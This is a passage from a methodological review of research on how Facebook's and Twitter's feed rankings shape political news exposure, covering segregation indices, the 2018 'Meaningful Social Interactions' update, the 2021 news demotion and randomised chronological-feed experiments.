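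A story's audience often differs from its outlet's usual one. In *Curation Bubbles*, Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) matched 1.6 million Twitter accounts to US voter records and examined about 370,000 political stories that these users shared in 2017 and 2018. They scored each story and each outlet from −1, if only Democrats shared it, to +1, if only Republicans did. The *Wall Street Journal* scored a moderate −0.34, close to the average for all sharing in their Twitter data. But the *Journal* stories that Republicans shared most disproportionately were largely conservative opinion pieces, while the ones Democrats favoured were all news reports that were good for Democrats or bad for Republicans.

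The problem is worst for outlets that look moderate, because a moderate average can come from stories that everyone shares or from a mixture of left-wing and right-wing favourites. An extreme average requires nearly every story to draw the same side. At the *New York Times*, which scored −0.59, only 5% of stories had audiences substantially different from the outlet's average. One of them was an editorial condemning the shooting of the Republican congressman Steve Scalise, which scored +0.25.

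People rated which party a story would appeal to without being told who had shared it. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the story's score (0.75) than with the outlet's (0.55). Green and colleagues oversampled stories whose score differed from their outlet's, so the gap between the correlations would be smaller in an ordinary sample. They found the same mixture within outlets in Facebook data on shares and views, but could not isolate how much the ranking contributed to it.

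This supports Messing's preference for counting each story. The website result is still meaningful, because a feed that shows people fewer links to mixed sites has changed. But that result cannot show that the ranking made the two sides' news more separate.

### The reply

González-Bailón and Lazer replied in the same issue. They did not dispute that the overall story-level index is about the same before and after ranking, but argued that this average hides opposite effects. After ranking, segregation was higher for stories from friends and pages and much lower for stories from groups. Messing had mentioned the rise for friends and pages but called it a trace, whereas they considered it substantial as well as statistically significant.

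The reply is persuasive on this point. If one effect raises segregation and another lowers it by a similar amount, the ranking still has an effect, and a user who belongs to no groups may experience only the increase. But the abstract of the 2023 paper states without qualification that segregation increases from potential to actual exposure. For political news as a whole, this is true only when segregation is measured by website.

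The reply also cites people strongly interested in politics, for whom the story-level index did rise during most of the period. The study identified them by their engagement with political posts, which depends partly on what the ranking had shown them. The result is relevant to claims about highly engaged users, but it provides little evidence about the other 90%.

Both letters also cite the experiment that gave some Facebook users a chronological feed. That experiment cannot settle this dispute, because it compares the ranked feed with a chronological feed rather than with the inventory. Ranked feeds could be less one-sided than chronological feeds and still be more one-sided than the inventory.

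The strongest remaining evidence in the reply concerns polarisation, by which the team means how far stories' audiences are from an even balance. Polarisation rose after ranking, even when each story counted separately, and more stories had almost entirely conservative audiences. This can be true alongside Messing's observation that the ranking showed both sides more liberal content, so that conservatives saw more news from the other side than their friends had shared. The two findings seem to conflict, but invented figures for equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, each seeing 100 stories, can satisfy both, and the segregation index need not change.

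| | In inventories | In feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning stories per conservative | 70 | 60 |
| Right-leaning stories per liberal | 20 | 12 |
| Conservative share of the audience for right-leaning stories | 78% | 83% |
| Conservative share of the audience for left-leaning stories | 27% | 31% |
| Segregation index by story | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Here the ranking demotes right-leaning stories for everyone, which makes conservatives' feeds more mixed and liberals' feeds less mixed. Right-leaning stories lose a larger fraction of their liberal viewers than of their conservative ones, so the remaining audience is more uniformly conservative. The index can therefore stay the same even when what each side sees changes a lot. Messing thinks Facebook's penalties for misinformation and other borderline content could explain the shift towards liberal content, since conservative posts were probably more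 likely to incur them. If so, a "filter bubble" for liberals would result partly from the ranking keeping false stories out of their feeds.

### Scoring the text instead of the audience

Counting each story separately has a weakness of its own. If a conservative website and a liberal one both publish the same news agency report, the index treats it as two stories with separate audiences. Segregation therefore measures whether the two sides read different items, even if those items say the same thing.

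In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) avoid this by scoring the text of each article. They trained a language model on experts' ratings and applied it to about a million articles that some 100 US outlets published in 2019. They compared the average slant of the articles that Republicans and Democrats clicked on Facebook. On a scale from −1 to +1, the difference was 0.16, which is 89% of the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. When they gave every article its outlet's average slant, the difference fell to 0.10.

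The same data allow a rough breakdown by step. The gap in what people saw was already 83% as large as the gap in what they clicked, so selective clicking added relatively little. Using a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Braghieri and colleagues estimate that the gap in exposure would still have been at least 60% of its actual size if feeds had simply reflected what users' friends shared. The remainder, up to 40%, can't all be attributed to the ranking because it includes news from pages that users chose to follow.

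### What the steps leave open

The method attributes every post in the inventory to the network, including posts from friends, pages and groups that users added because Facebook suggested them. Messing writes that González-Bailón and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement, and that he should have stressed it more in his own earlier work. The limitation matters most for pages and groups, which carried the most segregated news. A small change at the ranking step therefore doesn't show that Facebook's algorithms as a whole had a small effect.

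Users also react to what the feed shows them. Nadia's inventory today depends partly on what her friends' feeds showed them yesterday, because her friends reshare some of it. If she skips stories from the other side this month, the ranking may show her fewer next month, and the drop will appear in the logs as an effect of the ranking even though it began with her choice. Recalculating her feed under another ranking while keeping the recorded inventory would leave out both her friends' reactions and her own.

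The difference between two steps also doesn't come from a randomised experiment. In 2014 the ranking took account of how much a user interacted with each friend, which can push cross-cutting stories down without any information about politics. That loss is still part of the ranking's effect relative to the inventory, but it doesn't show that Facebook demoted stories because they were cross-cutting. In a follow-up post, the Facebook team lists that as an open question and says that many such causal questions require experiments or something close to them.

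Scrolling also blurs the boundary between ranking and user choice. A story ranked 200th reaches someone who scrolls for an hour but not someone who leaves after five minutes. If annoying political posts make people close the app, the stories they miss appear in the logs as a loss at the ranking step, even though their decision to leave contributed to it.

Anyone repeating the exercise on today's Feed would have to trace recommended posts separately from posts by followed accounts. They would also need new figures for liberals and conservatives, because Facebook has changed how it treats news since 2020. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* found that low-quality sources lost visibility most sharply in those years and then gained most in 2025. In 2020, 97% of the links that fact-checkers had rated as misinformation had mainly conservative audiences,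 so such changes probably affected conservatives' feeds more than liberals'.

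## Using a known change in the ranking

When a platform replaces its ranking, everyone's feed changes, but people's friendships and subscriptions stay much the same from one day to the next. If a party's posts suddenly spread further that week, the new ranking is a likely cause. Researchers can look for such a jump from outside the platform. They can also observe what happened when the ranking actually changed, which they cannot do with a single set of feed logs.

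The researcher compares V(r, g) just before the change with V(r′, g) just after it. Because all users get the new ranking, the second figure includes the indirect effects on friends' reshares. The baseline is the previous ranking, so this kind of study can show that an update helped a party, but not whether the party does better than it would in a chronological feed.

### What the comparison requires

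A jump is good evidence about the ranking only under certain conditions:

- The researcher knows when the new ranking reached users. An announcement gives only a rough date if the platform introduces the change over several months.
- Nothing else that affects the posts happens at the same time, such as an election or another update.
- The follow graph stays stable, which is plausible over a few weeks but less so over a year.
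- Pages keep posting the same kind of content in the same quantity. If they adapt to the new ranking, the result combines the ranking's effect with theirs.
- A comparison group shows what would have happened without the update. It has to respond to outside events in the same way as the posts under study, and the update must not affect it.

Suppose the party's posts receive one million impressions in the month before an update and 700,000 in the month after. Posts about gardening, which the update doesn't affect, fall from two million to 1.8 million because people spend less time on Facebook in summer. The estimated effect is the ratio of the two changes:

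(700,000 / 1,000,000) ÷ (1,800,000 / 2,000,000) = 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78.

The update therefore reduced the party's impressions by about 22%, not 30%. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes parallel trends, which here means that the party's impressions would also have fallen by 10% without the update.

### Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update

Researchers have most often used the "Meaningful Social Interactions" update, which Facebook announced on 11 January 2018. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and Facebook wanted people to interact more with friends and family. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz reports the points that an internal note assigned to each kind of interaction for the first half of 2018.

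| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If interactions between friends counted in full, a friend's five-word comment on Nadia's post earned 30 points and a stranger's earned nine. The stranger's comment still counted as much as nine likes from friends. The update thus favoured both close ties, which tend to be politically similar, and posts that start arguments.

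One component of Facebook's ranking, "downstream MSI", directly rewarded long cascades. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that it raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Facebook reduced this component for civic and health information in spring 2020.

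The update meets few of the conditions perfectly. Facebook introduced it over the first few months of 2018 and kept adjusting it. By the end of September 2018, Metz reports, the company was using a different balance of interactions and video in 11 countries. In January 2018, a separate update also changed how Facebook ranked news sources, to favour outlets that people trusted. Before the launch, Facebook had tried three strengths of the new formula on a subset of users. That would have been a cleaner test, but outside researchers have had to use the launch itself.

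### Pages changed what they posted

Political parties noticed the new incentives. Hagey and Horwitz quote an internal Facebook report from April 2019 in which one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the update. If negative posts spread further in Poland in 2019 than in 2017, part of the reason was that there were more of them. Over a long period, this increase can reasonably be counted as an effect of the ranking, which prompted it, but it is separate from the effect of ranking the same inventory differently.

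*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) shows how easily the effects of the feed algorithm and the friend network can be confused. The researchers collected the lists of public pages and groups that 1,115 US users followed, and retrieved 193 million posts that a sample of those pages and groups published between 2012 and 2023. They used a statistical model to forecast the political share of these posts from its earlier trend, then compared the forecast with the actual share after three Facebook updates. After the January 2018 update, the political share was 15.5% higher than forecast in the first year (for example, about 23% instead of 20%) and 22.1% higher by the fourth. The number of political posts hardly differed from the forecast.

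Zaman and colleagues conclude that the update made feeds more political by filtering out non-political posts, but their data can't show this because it includes every post that pages and groups published, even those the ranking hid from everyone. A rise of 15.5% in the political share with no change in the number of political posts means that pages and groups published about 13% fewer posts in total than forecast. Most likely, they cut back on non-political posts, perhaps because those no longer reached many people. The political share of what users saw may have changed by more or less than 15.5%.

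The forecasts are also a problem because they rely partly on overall activity levels, which the 2018 update was designed to change. The study reports a 9.1% rise in the four years after a June 2016 update that favoured friends and family, but more than half of that period came after January 2018, so the figure includes the later update's effect.

### Local party pages in 2018 and 2019

The update may also have helped Republicans more than Democrats. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, used data from January 2016 to August 2021 on reactions, comments and shares for more than a thousand local party organisations in the United States. For years, local Democrats and Republicans had received similar engagement. In an interview with Kissell, in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*,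 the researchers gave total shares for the same six months in two different years.

| Shares of local parties' posts | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6 times |
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11.2 times |

Republican pages went from two-thirds as many shares as Democratic pages to twice as many, roughly a threefold relative increase, although Democratic pages posted more often in 2019. The number of shares grew enormously for both parties, so the Republican gain did not come at the Democrats' expense.

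Reuning and colleagues estimated the date of the change rather than assuming it, using a changepoint model, which looks for the moment when a series shifts in behaviour. The model placed the shift near the end of 2018, about nine months or more after Facebook announced the update. The delay also creates a problem for the table, because the first half of 2018 was not a period under the old ranking. Facebook was already introducing the new ranking for most of those six months, and the Democrats were ahead during that time.

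The effect may have been delayed, either because the people running Republican pages needed time to learn what the new formula rewarded or because Facebook adjusted the formula that autumn. But a researcher who allows for delays can match almost any shift to some change at Facebook. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* lists 399 relevant company announcements between 2016 and early 2025, about one every eight days. The same study found a shift in reactions to national news outlets in March 2018, about two months after the update was announced, so the update seems to have affected at least some pages much sooner.

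The midterm elections of November 2018 are a competing explanation. The Week's *Democrats are dominating Facebook this midterm season* reported that Democratic candidates received 15.1 million Facebook interactions in 30 days of the campaign, against 5.4 million for Republicans. After the vote, Democrats may have become less enthusiastic, and Republicans may have begun preparing to defend the presidency.

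Twitter serves as the comparison group. If Republicans had simply become more enthusiastic, their local parties should have gained there too, but Reuning and colleagues found no similar rise, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. This is the best evidence that something specific to Facebook was involved, but it isn't conclusive because the two platforms have different users, and new Republican activists may have joined Facebook rather than Twitter. Members of Congress also show a different pattern from local parties. By early 2020, the typical Republican lawmaker was getting more engagement than the typical Democrat on both platforms, according to Pew Research Center's *Congress Soars to New Heights on Social Media* (2020).

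Without view counts, we cannot rule out that Republican pages had simply gained more followers or more enthusiastic ones. Even if the ranking change was the cause, it may not have treated the parties differently, because the same change has a larger effect in a more homophilous network. Reuning and colleagues say it "seems possible" that the update was responsible, but that they cannot identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

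### Estimating how far shares travel between political groups

Shaw had the view counts that the study of local parties lacked. His Meta dataset gives monthly views and shares for web links that people had shared on Facebook at least 100 times. It divides US users into five political groups, from −2 (very left-wing) to 2 (very right-wing). Each user stays in the same group throughout, so changes in the figures can't come from people moving between groups.

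Shaw wanted to know how many views in each group result from a share in another. Within a single month the relationship could run either way, since people share what they have seen. He therefore used each month's shares to predict the next month's views, which cannot have caused them. For link k, a sharing group i and a viewing group j, the equation is

views(k, j, t+1) = β × views(k, j, t) + [θ − χ × |i − j|] × shares(k, i, t) + error.

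The term with β accounts for how widely the viewing group had already seen the link. θ is the number of extra views that one share brings the following month within the sharer's own group, and χ is the number lost with each step of political distance. Shaw estimated the equation separately for every month and used χ as his measure of homophily. The rows below use invented values.

| | Same group | 1 step away | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
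|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 20, χ = 2 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| θ = 20, χ = 4 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| θ = 40, χ = 4 | 40 | 36 | 32 | 28 | 24 |

Shaw's estimates of χ rose over the three months after January 2018, and every estimate after the update was higher than every estimate before it. He describes the increase as 117%, or roughly a doubling, but that figure comes from a coefficient of 1.17 in a regression of the logarithm of χ. A coefficient this large can't be read as a percentage change. If the logarithm is natural, it means χ rose by a factor of e^1.17, or about 3.2. His other regressions, which use different measures of distance and shorter periods, imply factors between about 2.4 and 3.5.

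He then examined the news that people shared, focusing on 35 large outlets. Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts that homophily helps unreliable articles and hurts reliable ones. After the update, outlets that scored below about 0.48 on a survey-based reliability scale, close to *USA Today*'s score, mostly gained shares, and those above it mostly lost them. People also became more inclined to reshare the news they saw from their own side, a tendency Shaw calls tribalism.

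He expresses these results as elasticities, the percentage change in an outcome for each 1% rise in homophily.

| Outcome | Elasticity | Implied rise after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tribalism of sharing | 0.44 | about 67% |
| Lead of unreliable outlets over reliable ones | 0.39 | about 57% |
| Average divisiveness of shared articles | 0.05 | about 6% |

The last column is each elasticity multiplied by 1.17 and converted from logarithms. It shows the changes in the outcomes on which the elasticities are based. Shaw used the update's timing as an instrument, a source of variation that is supposed to affect the outcomes only through homophily. Because there is only one switch from "before" to "after", each elasticity is the change in the outcome divided by the change in homophily, computed from 18 monthly figures.

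### How much Shaw's estimates can bear

The control for earlier views is meant to remove links that spread because the ranking predicted that people would like them, but it probably removes only part of this effect. Suppose conservatives saw two articles 100,000 times each in January, and shared the first 1,000 times and the second 200 times. A ranking that learns from shares would show the first article to more conservatives in February, including those who follow the outlet's own page and have no friend who shared it. In the equation, those views would count as the result of conservatives' shares reaching other conservatives, so χ would be positive even if no reshares reached anyone.

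If the bias were constant, it would largely cancel out in a comparison of the months before and after the update. But the update gave more weight to predicted comments and reshares, so the ranking may have started responding more strongly to each group's tastes just when χ rose.

The bottom row of the table with invented values shows another difficulty. χ doubles, but so do the views from every share, and the most distant group still gets 60% as many views as the sharer's own group. By Shaw's measure homophily has doubled, although the political mix of people who see a share hasn't changed. An update that promoted reshares in general could produce this result, and dividing χ by θ would show whether it did.

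Even an accurate χ would combine the homophily of users' own connections with what the ranking adds. Shaw attributes the increase to the platform. This is reasonable, because friendships don't change that much in a few weeks, and the estimate using only three months on each side of the update is nearly as large. But we can't separate the contributions of friends and ranking to χ in any one month without data on who was friends with whom.

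The elasticities depend on a stronger assumption, that the update changed people's sharing only by making the network more homophilous. That assumption is hard to accept for divisiveness, because a formula that gives 30 points to a comment and one to a like could promote divisive articles directly, even if every share reached the same people as before.

The other update of January 2018, which favoured trusted sources, probably made Shaw's result on reliability smaller, because it should have helped reliable outlets and they lost ground. Shaw argues instead that the update targeted fringe outlets and that his sample is mainstream, which is not quite right, since the sample includes Infowars and Breitbart. The reliability result also has the best comparison group. Visits to the same outlets' websites and Google searches for their names showed no similar break in early 2018. The pattern doesn't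 hold for every outlet's overall audience, though. Breitbart, one of the least trusted outlets in the survey, lost 46% of its web traffic in the first half of 2018 compared with the preceding six months, according to Hagey and Horwitz.

Shaw reports in an appendix that the news in people's feeds did not become more like-minded at the time of the update, and an earlier draft says it became slightly less so. This is his most useful result for judging the algorithm's share of exposure. He explains it by noting that the update also reduced posts directly from publishers' pages, which users had chosen to follow and which tended to match their politics. A ranking can therefore strengthen the effect of like-minded friends while leaving the overall political balance of the feed about the same. If he is also right about tribalism, people's resharing became more partisan even though the news they saw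 did not.

### The demotion of news from 2021

The largest change in spread that researchers have linked to a Facebook policy came later. In February 2021 Facebook announced that it would test showing people less political content, and over the next two years it extended the policy and added to it. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* followed 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025. Like Reuning and colleagues, the team first used a model to find the shifts and then looked for events near them. These are the team's estimates for some of the periods between shifts.

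| Period | Average reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| March 2017 – March 2018 | 1,963 |
| March 2018 – April 2020 | 1,551 |
| April 2020 – March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021 – April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April – October 2022 | 1,185 |
| October 2022 – June 2023 | 845 |
| June 2023 – April 2024 | 520 |
| April – December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024 – February 2025 | 1,193 |

The 78% fall, from 2,397 to 520, is measured from a period that included a pandemic and a presidential election, when interest in news was unusually high, so some decline was likely anyway. After the 2016 election, reactions fell by 40% without any such policy. Measured from the calmer period between 2018 and 2020, the fall is about two-thirds, still far larger than the drop of about a fifth in March 2018.

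The outlets kept posting at a steady rate, so a shortage of news doesn't explain the fall. Zaman and colleagues likewise found that pages and groups published only about half a percent fewer political posts than forecast after the 2021 change. They took this as a sign that the policy had little impact, but a demotion limits who sees posts, which their data wouldn't show.

The study used 21 pages unrelated to news as a comparison group, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. Before 2021, reactions to news and non-news posts had moved roughly in parallel, with no statistically significant difference between their trends. Afterwards they diverged sharply, and reactions to the non-news pages rose by 78%. This makes it unlikely that people were simply leaving Facebook or reacting less to everything.

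The update probably affected the comparison group too. When Facebook removed news from feeds, it had to fill the space with something else, which may have included posts from Netflix and the football league. A difference-in-differences calculation assumes that, without the policy, news would have risen as these non-news pages did, which gives a loss of about 88%. If the pages rose because removing news left room for them, that figure is too high, and the unadjusted fall in news is a better guide.

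The dates don't match exactly either. The model places one of the two sharpest drops in April 2022, and the range of likely dates ends two days before Meta announced that it was extending the policy to more users. Meta may have begun the extension before announcing it. The researchers accept that they can't link any drop to a single change, and they present their estimates as the combined effect of everything Facebook did around each date.

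Meta's reversal of the policy, announced on 7 January 2025, provides a second test. Reactions per news post almost doubled from the preceding period. A gradual loss of interest in news can explain the long decline but not a sudden recovery at about the time the policy ended. Donald Trump's return to the presidency that month could explain some of the recovery, and the data end on 13 February, too early to tell whether it lasted. Even so, news reactions fell under the policy and rose when it ended, which is considerably stronger evidence of the ranking's influence than the data on local parties, where the researchers could observe only one shift. This evidence concerns news as a whole and does not show whether the policy hurt one political side more than the other.

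## Randomising the feed inside the platform

A platform can randomly assign some users a chronological feed, leave the others with the ranked one and compare what the two groups see. Nadia's assignment doesn't depend on her politics, her friends or her subscriptions. If 40% of users lean towards the party and each group has 10,000 members, the shares who do will differ between the groups by less than 1.4 percentage points in 95% of random assignments. Random assignment also evens out their friends' politics and how strongly they feel about rents, which nobody has recorded.

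Homophily still accounts for much of what both groups see, but about equally in each, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Suppose a party's supporters see 20 of its posts a week in ranked feeds and 16 in chronological ones. The difference of four comes from the feed, however one-sided the supporters' friendships are. The researcher can work this out without the follow graph or the ranking scores. The result describes what happens to users who switch feeds while nearly everyone else keeps the usual one.

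### Twitter's holdback group

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues compared this holdback group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts in 2020, with a random 4% who had the ranked feed. They tracked 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries from 1 April to 15 August 2020. They counted a tweet as reaching someone if at least half of it stayed on their screen for half a second.

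Every major party reached more people in ranked feeds than in chronological ones, in some cases more than three times as many. In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking increased the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%, and in the United Kingdom, where it increased the Conservatives' reach by 176% and Labour's by 112%. The United States, Japan, France and Spain showed the same pattern, while the difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Leaving out senior members of the government did not change the overall pattern in Canada or the UK. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

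The gaps between parties are more informative than the size of any one figure. Huszár and colleagues measured reach as a share of everyone in the group, including people who did not open Twitter that day. If the ranked feed made people use Twitter more, nearly every party's reach would rise for that reason alone. The figures also combine the effect of reordering tweets with the effect of adding some from strangers, often ones that a followed account had liked.

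Because the holdback had lasted four years by 2020, the results probably include some of the ranking's long-run effect on whom people follow. Both groups received account suggestions, search results and trending topics, so the holdback does not measure the effect of those features.

Huszár and colleagues also examined about 100 million tweets that linked to news articles, using two sets of ratings of US outlets' political bias. With the AllSides ratings, the ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-leaning outlets slightly more than left-leaning ones, which it amplified by 12%. With the Ad Fontes Media ratings, it amplified left-leaning outlets by 10.5%, clearly less than the other categories, which differed little from one another. How left-leaning outlets compare with the rest therefore depends partly on who classifies the outlets.

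The amplification figures are much smaller for news than for parties, but this may be weak evidence of how the ranking treated news, because reach cannot rise above 100%. If 90% of people see at least one link to a left-wing outlet each day in the chronological feed, amplification cannot exceed about 11%, while a party whose legislators reach 5% of people can be amplified far more.

### Why a party can gain more than its politicians

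Huszár and colleagues found that amplification differed widely between parties as wholes, but they found no statistically significant link between party and amplification for individual politicians. Some politicians gained up to 400% in reach, while others lost reach.

Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person once, even if they see several of its politicians, as in the earlier example of two candidates. The table shows different amounts of overlap between the audiences of two politicians who each reach 10 people in the chronological feed and 15 in the ranked one, a gain of 50%.

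| Audiences in the chronological feed | Audiences in the ranked feed | People the party reaches | Party's amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10 people | 15 each, no overlap | 10 → 30 | +200% |
| 10 each, no overlap | 15 each, no overlap | 20 → 30 | +50% |
| 10 each, no overlap | The same 15 people | 20 → 15 | −25% |

To generalise this, let m be the number of the party's politicians whom the average person it reaches sees in a day. Then

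1 + party's amplification = (1 + average politician's amplification) × (m in chronological feeds ÷ m in ranked feeds),

where the average gives more weight to politicians with a larger chronological reach. In the top row of the table, m falls from 2 to 1, so the party's reach grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2 = 3.

When keen supporters follow dozens of their party's politicians, m is high in the chronological feed. A ranked feed might show each supporter only a few of those politicians and also show some of their tweets to people who follow none of them. The party's joint reach then rises steeply. If the other party's politicians have separate local followings, m starts close to 1 and can barely fall. The same ranking rule can therefore produce a gap between parties simply because their followers overlap to different degrees, which is a property of the follow graph.

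In Canada, the Conservatives' reach grew by a factor of 2.67 and the Liberals' by 1.43, so the Conservatives' factor was 1.87 times the Liberals'. For overlap alone to explain this difference, with the average politician gaining equally in both parties and m staying at 3 for the Liberals, m would have to fall from 5.6 to 3 for the Conservatives. That is a large fall, so overlap may be only part of the explanation. The test for individual politicians also gives a party leader and an obscure backbencher equal weight, so it could miss a real advantage for a few politicians with large audiences.

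Huszár and colleagues found that, relative to a chronological feed, Twitter's ranking increased the reach of most right-wing parties more than that of left-wing parties. This does not establish that the ranking gave right-wing parties' tweets higher scores, and they leave the cause of the gap to further research.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found that in February 2023 right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from Twitter's ranking than left-leaning or neutral ones. The paper measured each account separately, so overlap between audiences cannot explain the difference. But the accounts did not belong only to legislators, and Elon Musk had bought Twitter by then, so the result does not show what caused the gap in 2020.

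### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The team led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan, which ran the experiment that removed reshares, also tested a chronological feed. The test included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA. These users had agreed to take part after seeing an invitation at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group on each platform saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking.

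The Center for Social Media and Politics reports the average share of each kind of content in participants' feeds and how much that share changed under the chronological feed.

| Content | Facebook: share of feed | Change | Instagram: share of feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

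Facebook's ranking therefore held back political posts overall in that period. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that untrustworthy content rose so much because a chronological feed removes Meta's penalty for repeatedly sharing misinformation.

These figures are shares of the feed, and people with the chronological feed also spent less time on Facebook. Participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average US monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which means the chronological group spent about 21% less time there. If both groups saw the same number of posts per minute, the chronological group saw about 9% fewer political posts (1.152 × 0.79 = 0.91), even though politics took up more of their feed, and about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources. Whether Facebook's ranking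 increased exposure to politics therefore depends on whether exposure is measured by the number of political posts seen or by their share of the feed.

Iyer reports that under the chronological ordering, content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the Facebook feed to 48.1%, and content from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. The share from moderate sources rose, but the ratio of like-minded to opposing content stayed at about 2.6, as it had when the researchers removed reshares. The lean towards a user's own side therefore came mainly from friends, pages and groups rather than from the ranking, at least over three months.

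These figures again cover all content. Messing points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that, according to the study's supplement, the pattern reverses for political posts alone, with the ranking showing people less from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. This result is more relevant to the spread of political content, and it does not support the idea that Facebook's ranking was surrounding people with political allies in late 2020.

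After three months, participants' political attitudes had not changed significantly, and the two groups had similar levels of polarisation, political knowledge and political participation. The project's leaders suggest that the experiment may have been too short, or that it came too late, after people had used the platforms for many years. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that such an experiment cannot capture how a ranking influences attitudes by changing what people write, since it rewards certain kinds of posts. Everyone in the experiment read posts by authors who were still writing for the usual ranking.

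### Emergency changes to the ranking

Meta changed the usual ranking while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The paper on the experiment did not report these changes. Using Meta's data on views of web links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021.

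Bagchi and colleagues object that readers could credit Facebook's normal ranking with an effect that came partly from emergency measures. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues respond that this caveat does not cover a control condition that changed partway through the experiment.

In the experiment, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. (This is the same difference as the 68.8% rise in the table, which uses ranked feeds as the baseline.) Suppose the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop, were in force for all three months and had no effect on chronological feeds. Without them, the untrustworthy share in ranked feeds would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological level, or 22% lower. By this rough calculation, about half of the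 difference would remain even on assumptions that favour the objection.

Those assumptions probably exaggerate the problem. Only about 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell after election day, although some measures began earlier. The measures also reduced what other users saw and could reshare, which would have lowered the amount of untrustworthy content in chronological feeds too. But Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop, in which case the measures' true effect was larger than 24%. Bagchi and colleagues also classified sources differently from the experiment.

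The random assignment still made the comparison fair for that autumn, since both groups were studied over the same weeks. The result is harder to generalise to an ordinary month, because it is an average over several rankings and the public doesn't know exactly when most of them were in use. A platform could even adjust its ranking during a study to make itself look good. Anyone commissioning an experiment of this kind should therefore ask for a dated log of ranking changes.

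### When one user's feed affects another's

If Nadia has a chronological feed and her school friend has a ranked one, the ranking influences what he reshares, and his reshares enter her inventory. This is interference, the effect of one user's experimental condition on what other users see or do. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017), a study using LinkedIn's experiments, describes tests of feed rankings as a typical case. Huszár and colleagues accept that they could not isolate their holdback group from interference, and they expect that it made the measured differences smaller than the ranking's true effect.

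In the two-group model of resharing, an experiment on a small share of users can miss most of a new ranking's effect. When 80% of contacts are on the same side, a ranking that cuts the views per share from 30 to 27 reduces a post's total views by 78% if everyone gets it. If the platform instead tests the ranking on a few thousand scattered users, almost all the resharing still happens among people with the old ranking, so the number of reshares hardly changes. The test users see 10% fewer of those reshares, and the experiment measures a loss of only 10%.

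A larger experiment of the same kind would not help, because the difference between the groups would still be 10%. If half of all users got the new ranking at random, posts would spread much less, and views per post among people with the old ranking would fall by about 61% from their level before the experiment. The other half would lose the same reshares, so comparing the groups would not reveal that loss.

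Interference also distorts comparisons between parties. When 50% of contacts are on the same side, the full effect in the model is a 25% loss, but the experiment again measures a 10% loss. Two parties could therefore have identical experimental results but fare very differently when the platform launches the ranking for everyone, because one party's followers have more same-side contacts.

An experiment can instead overstate an effect when users compete for something scarce. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020), which describes Facebook's system for such experiments, gives the example of a food delivery service. If a new feature makes some customers order faster, they take drivers away from the customers without it, so the feature looks better than it is.

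Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, apply the criticism to the Meta election experiments, in which people outside the small groups of participants decided most of what participants could see. They regard interference as a fundamental barrier to conclusions about society as a whole, and one that cannot be corrected afterwards. That seems right for polarisation across a country, but it is too strong for exposure, since the experiments do measure how changing a person's feed changes what that person sees. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe the findings on exposure as more stable than those on attitudes.

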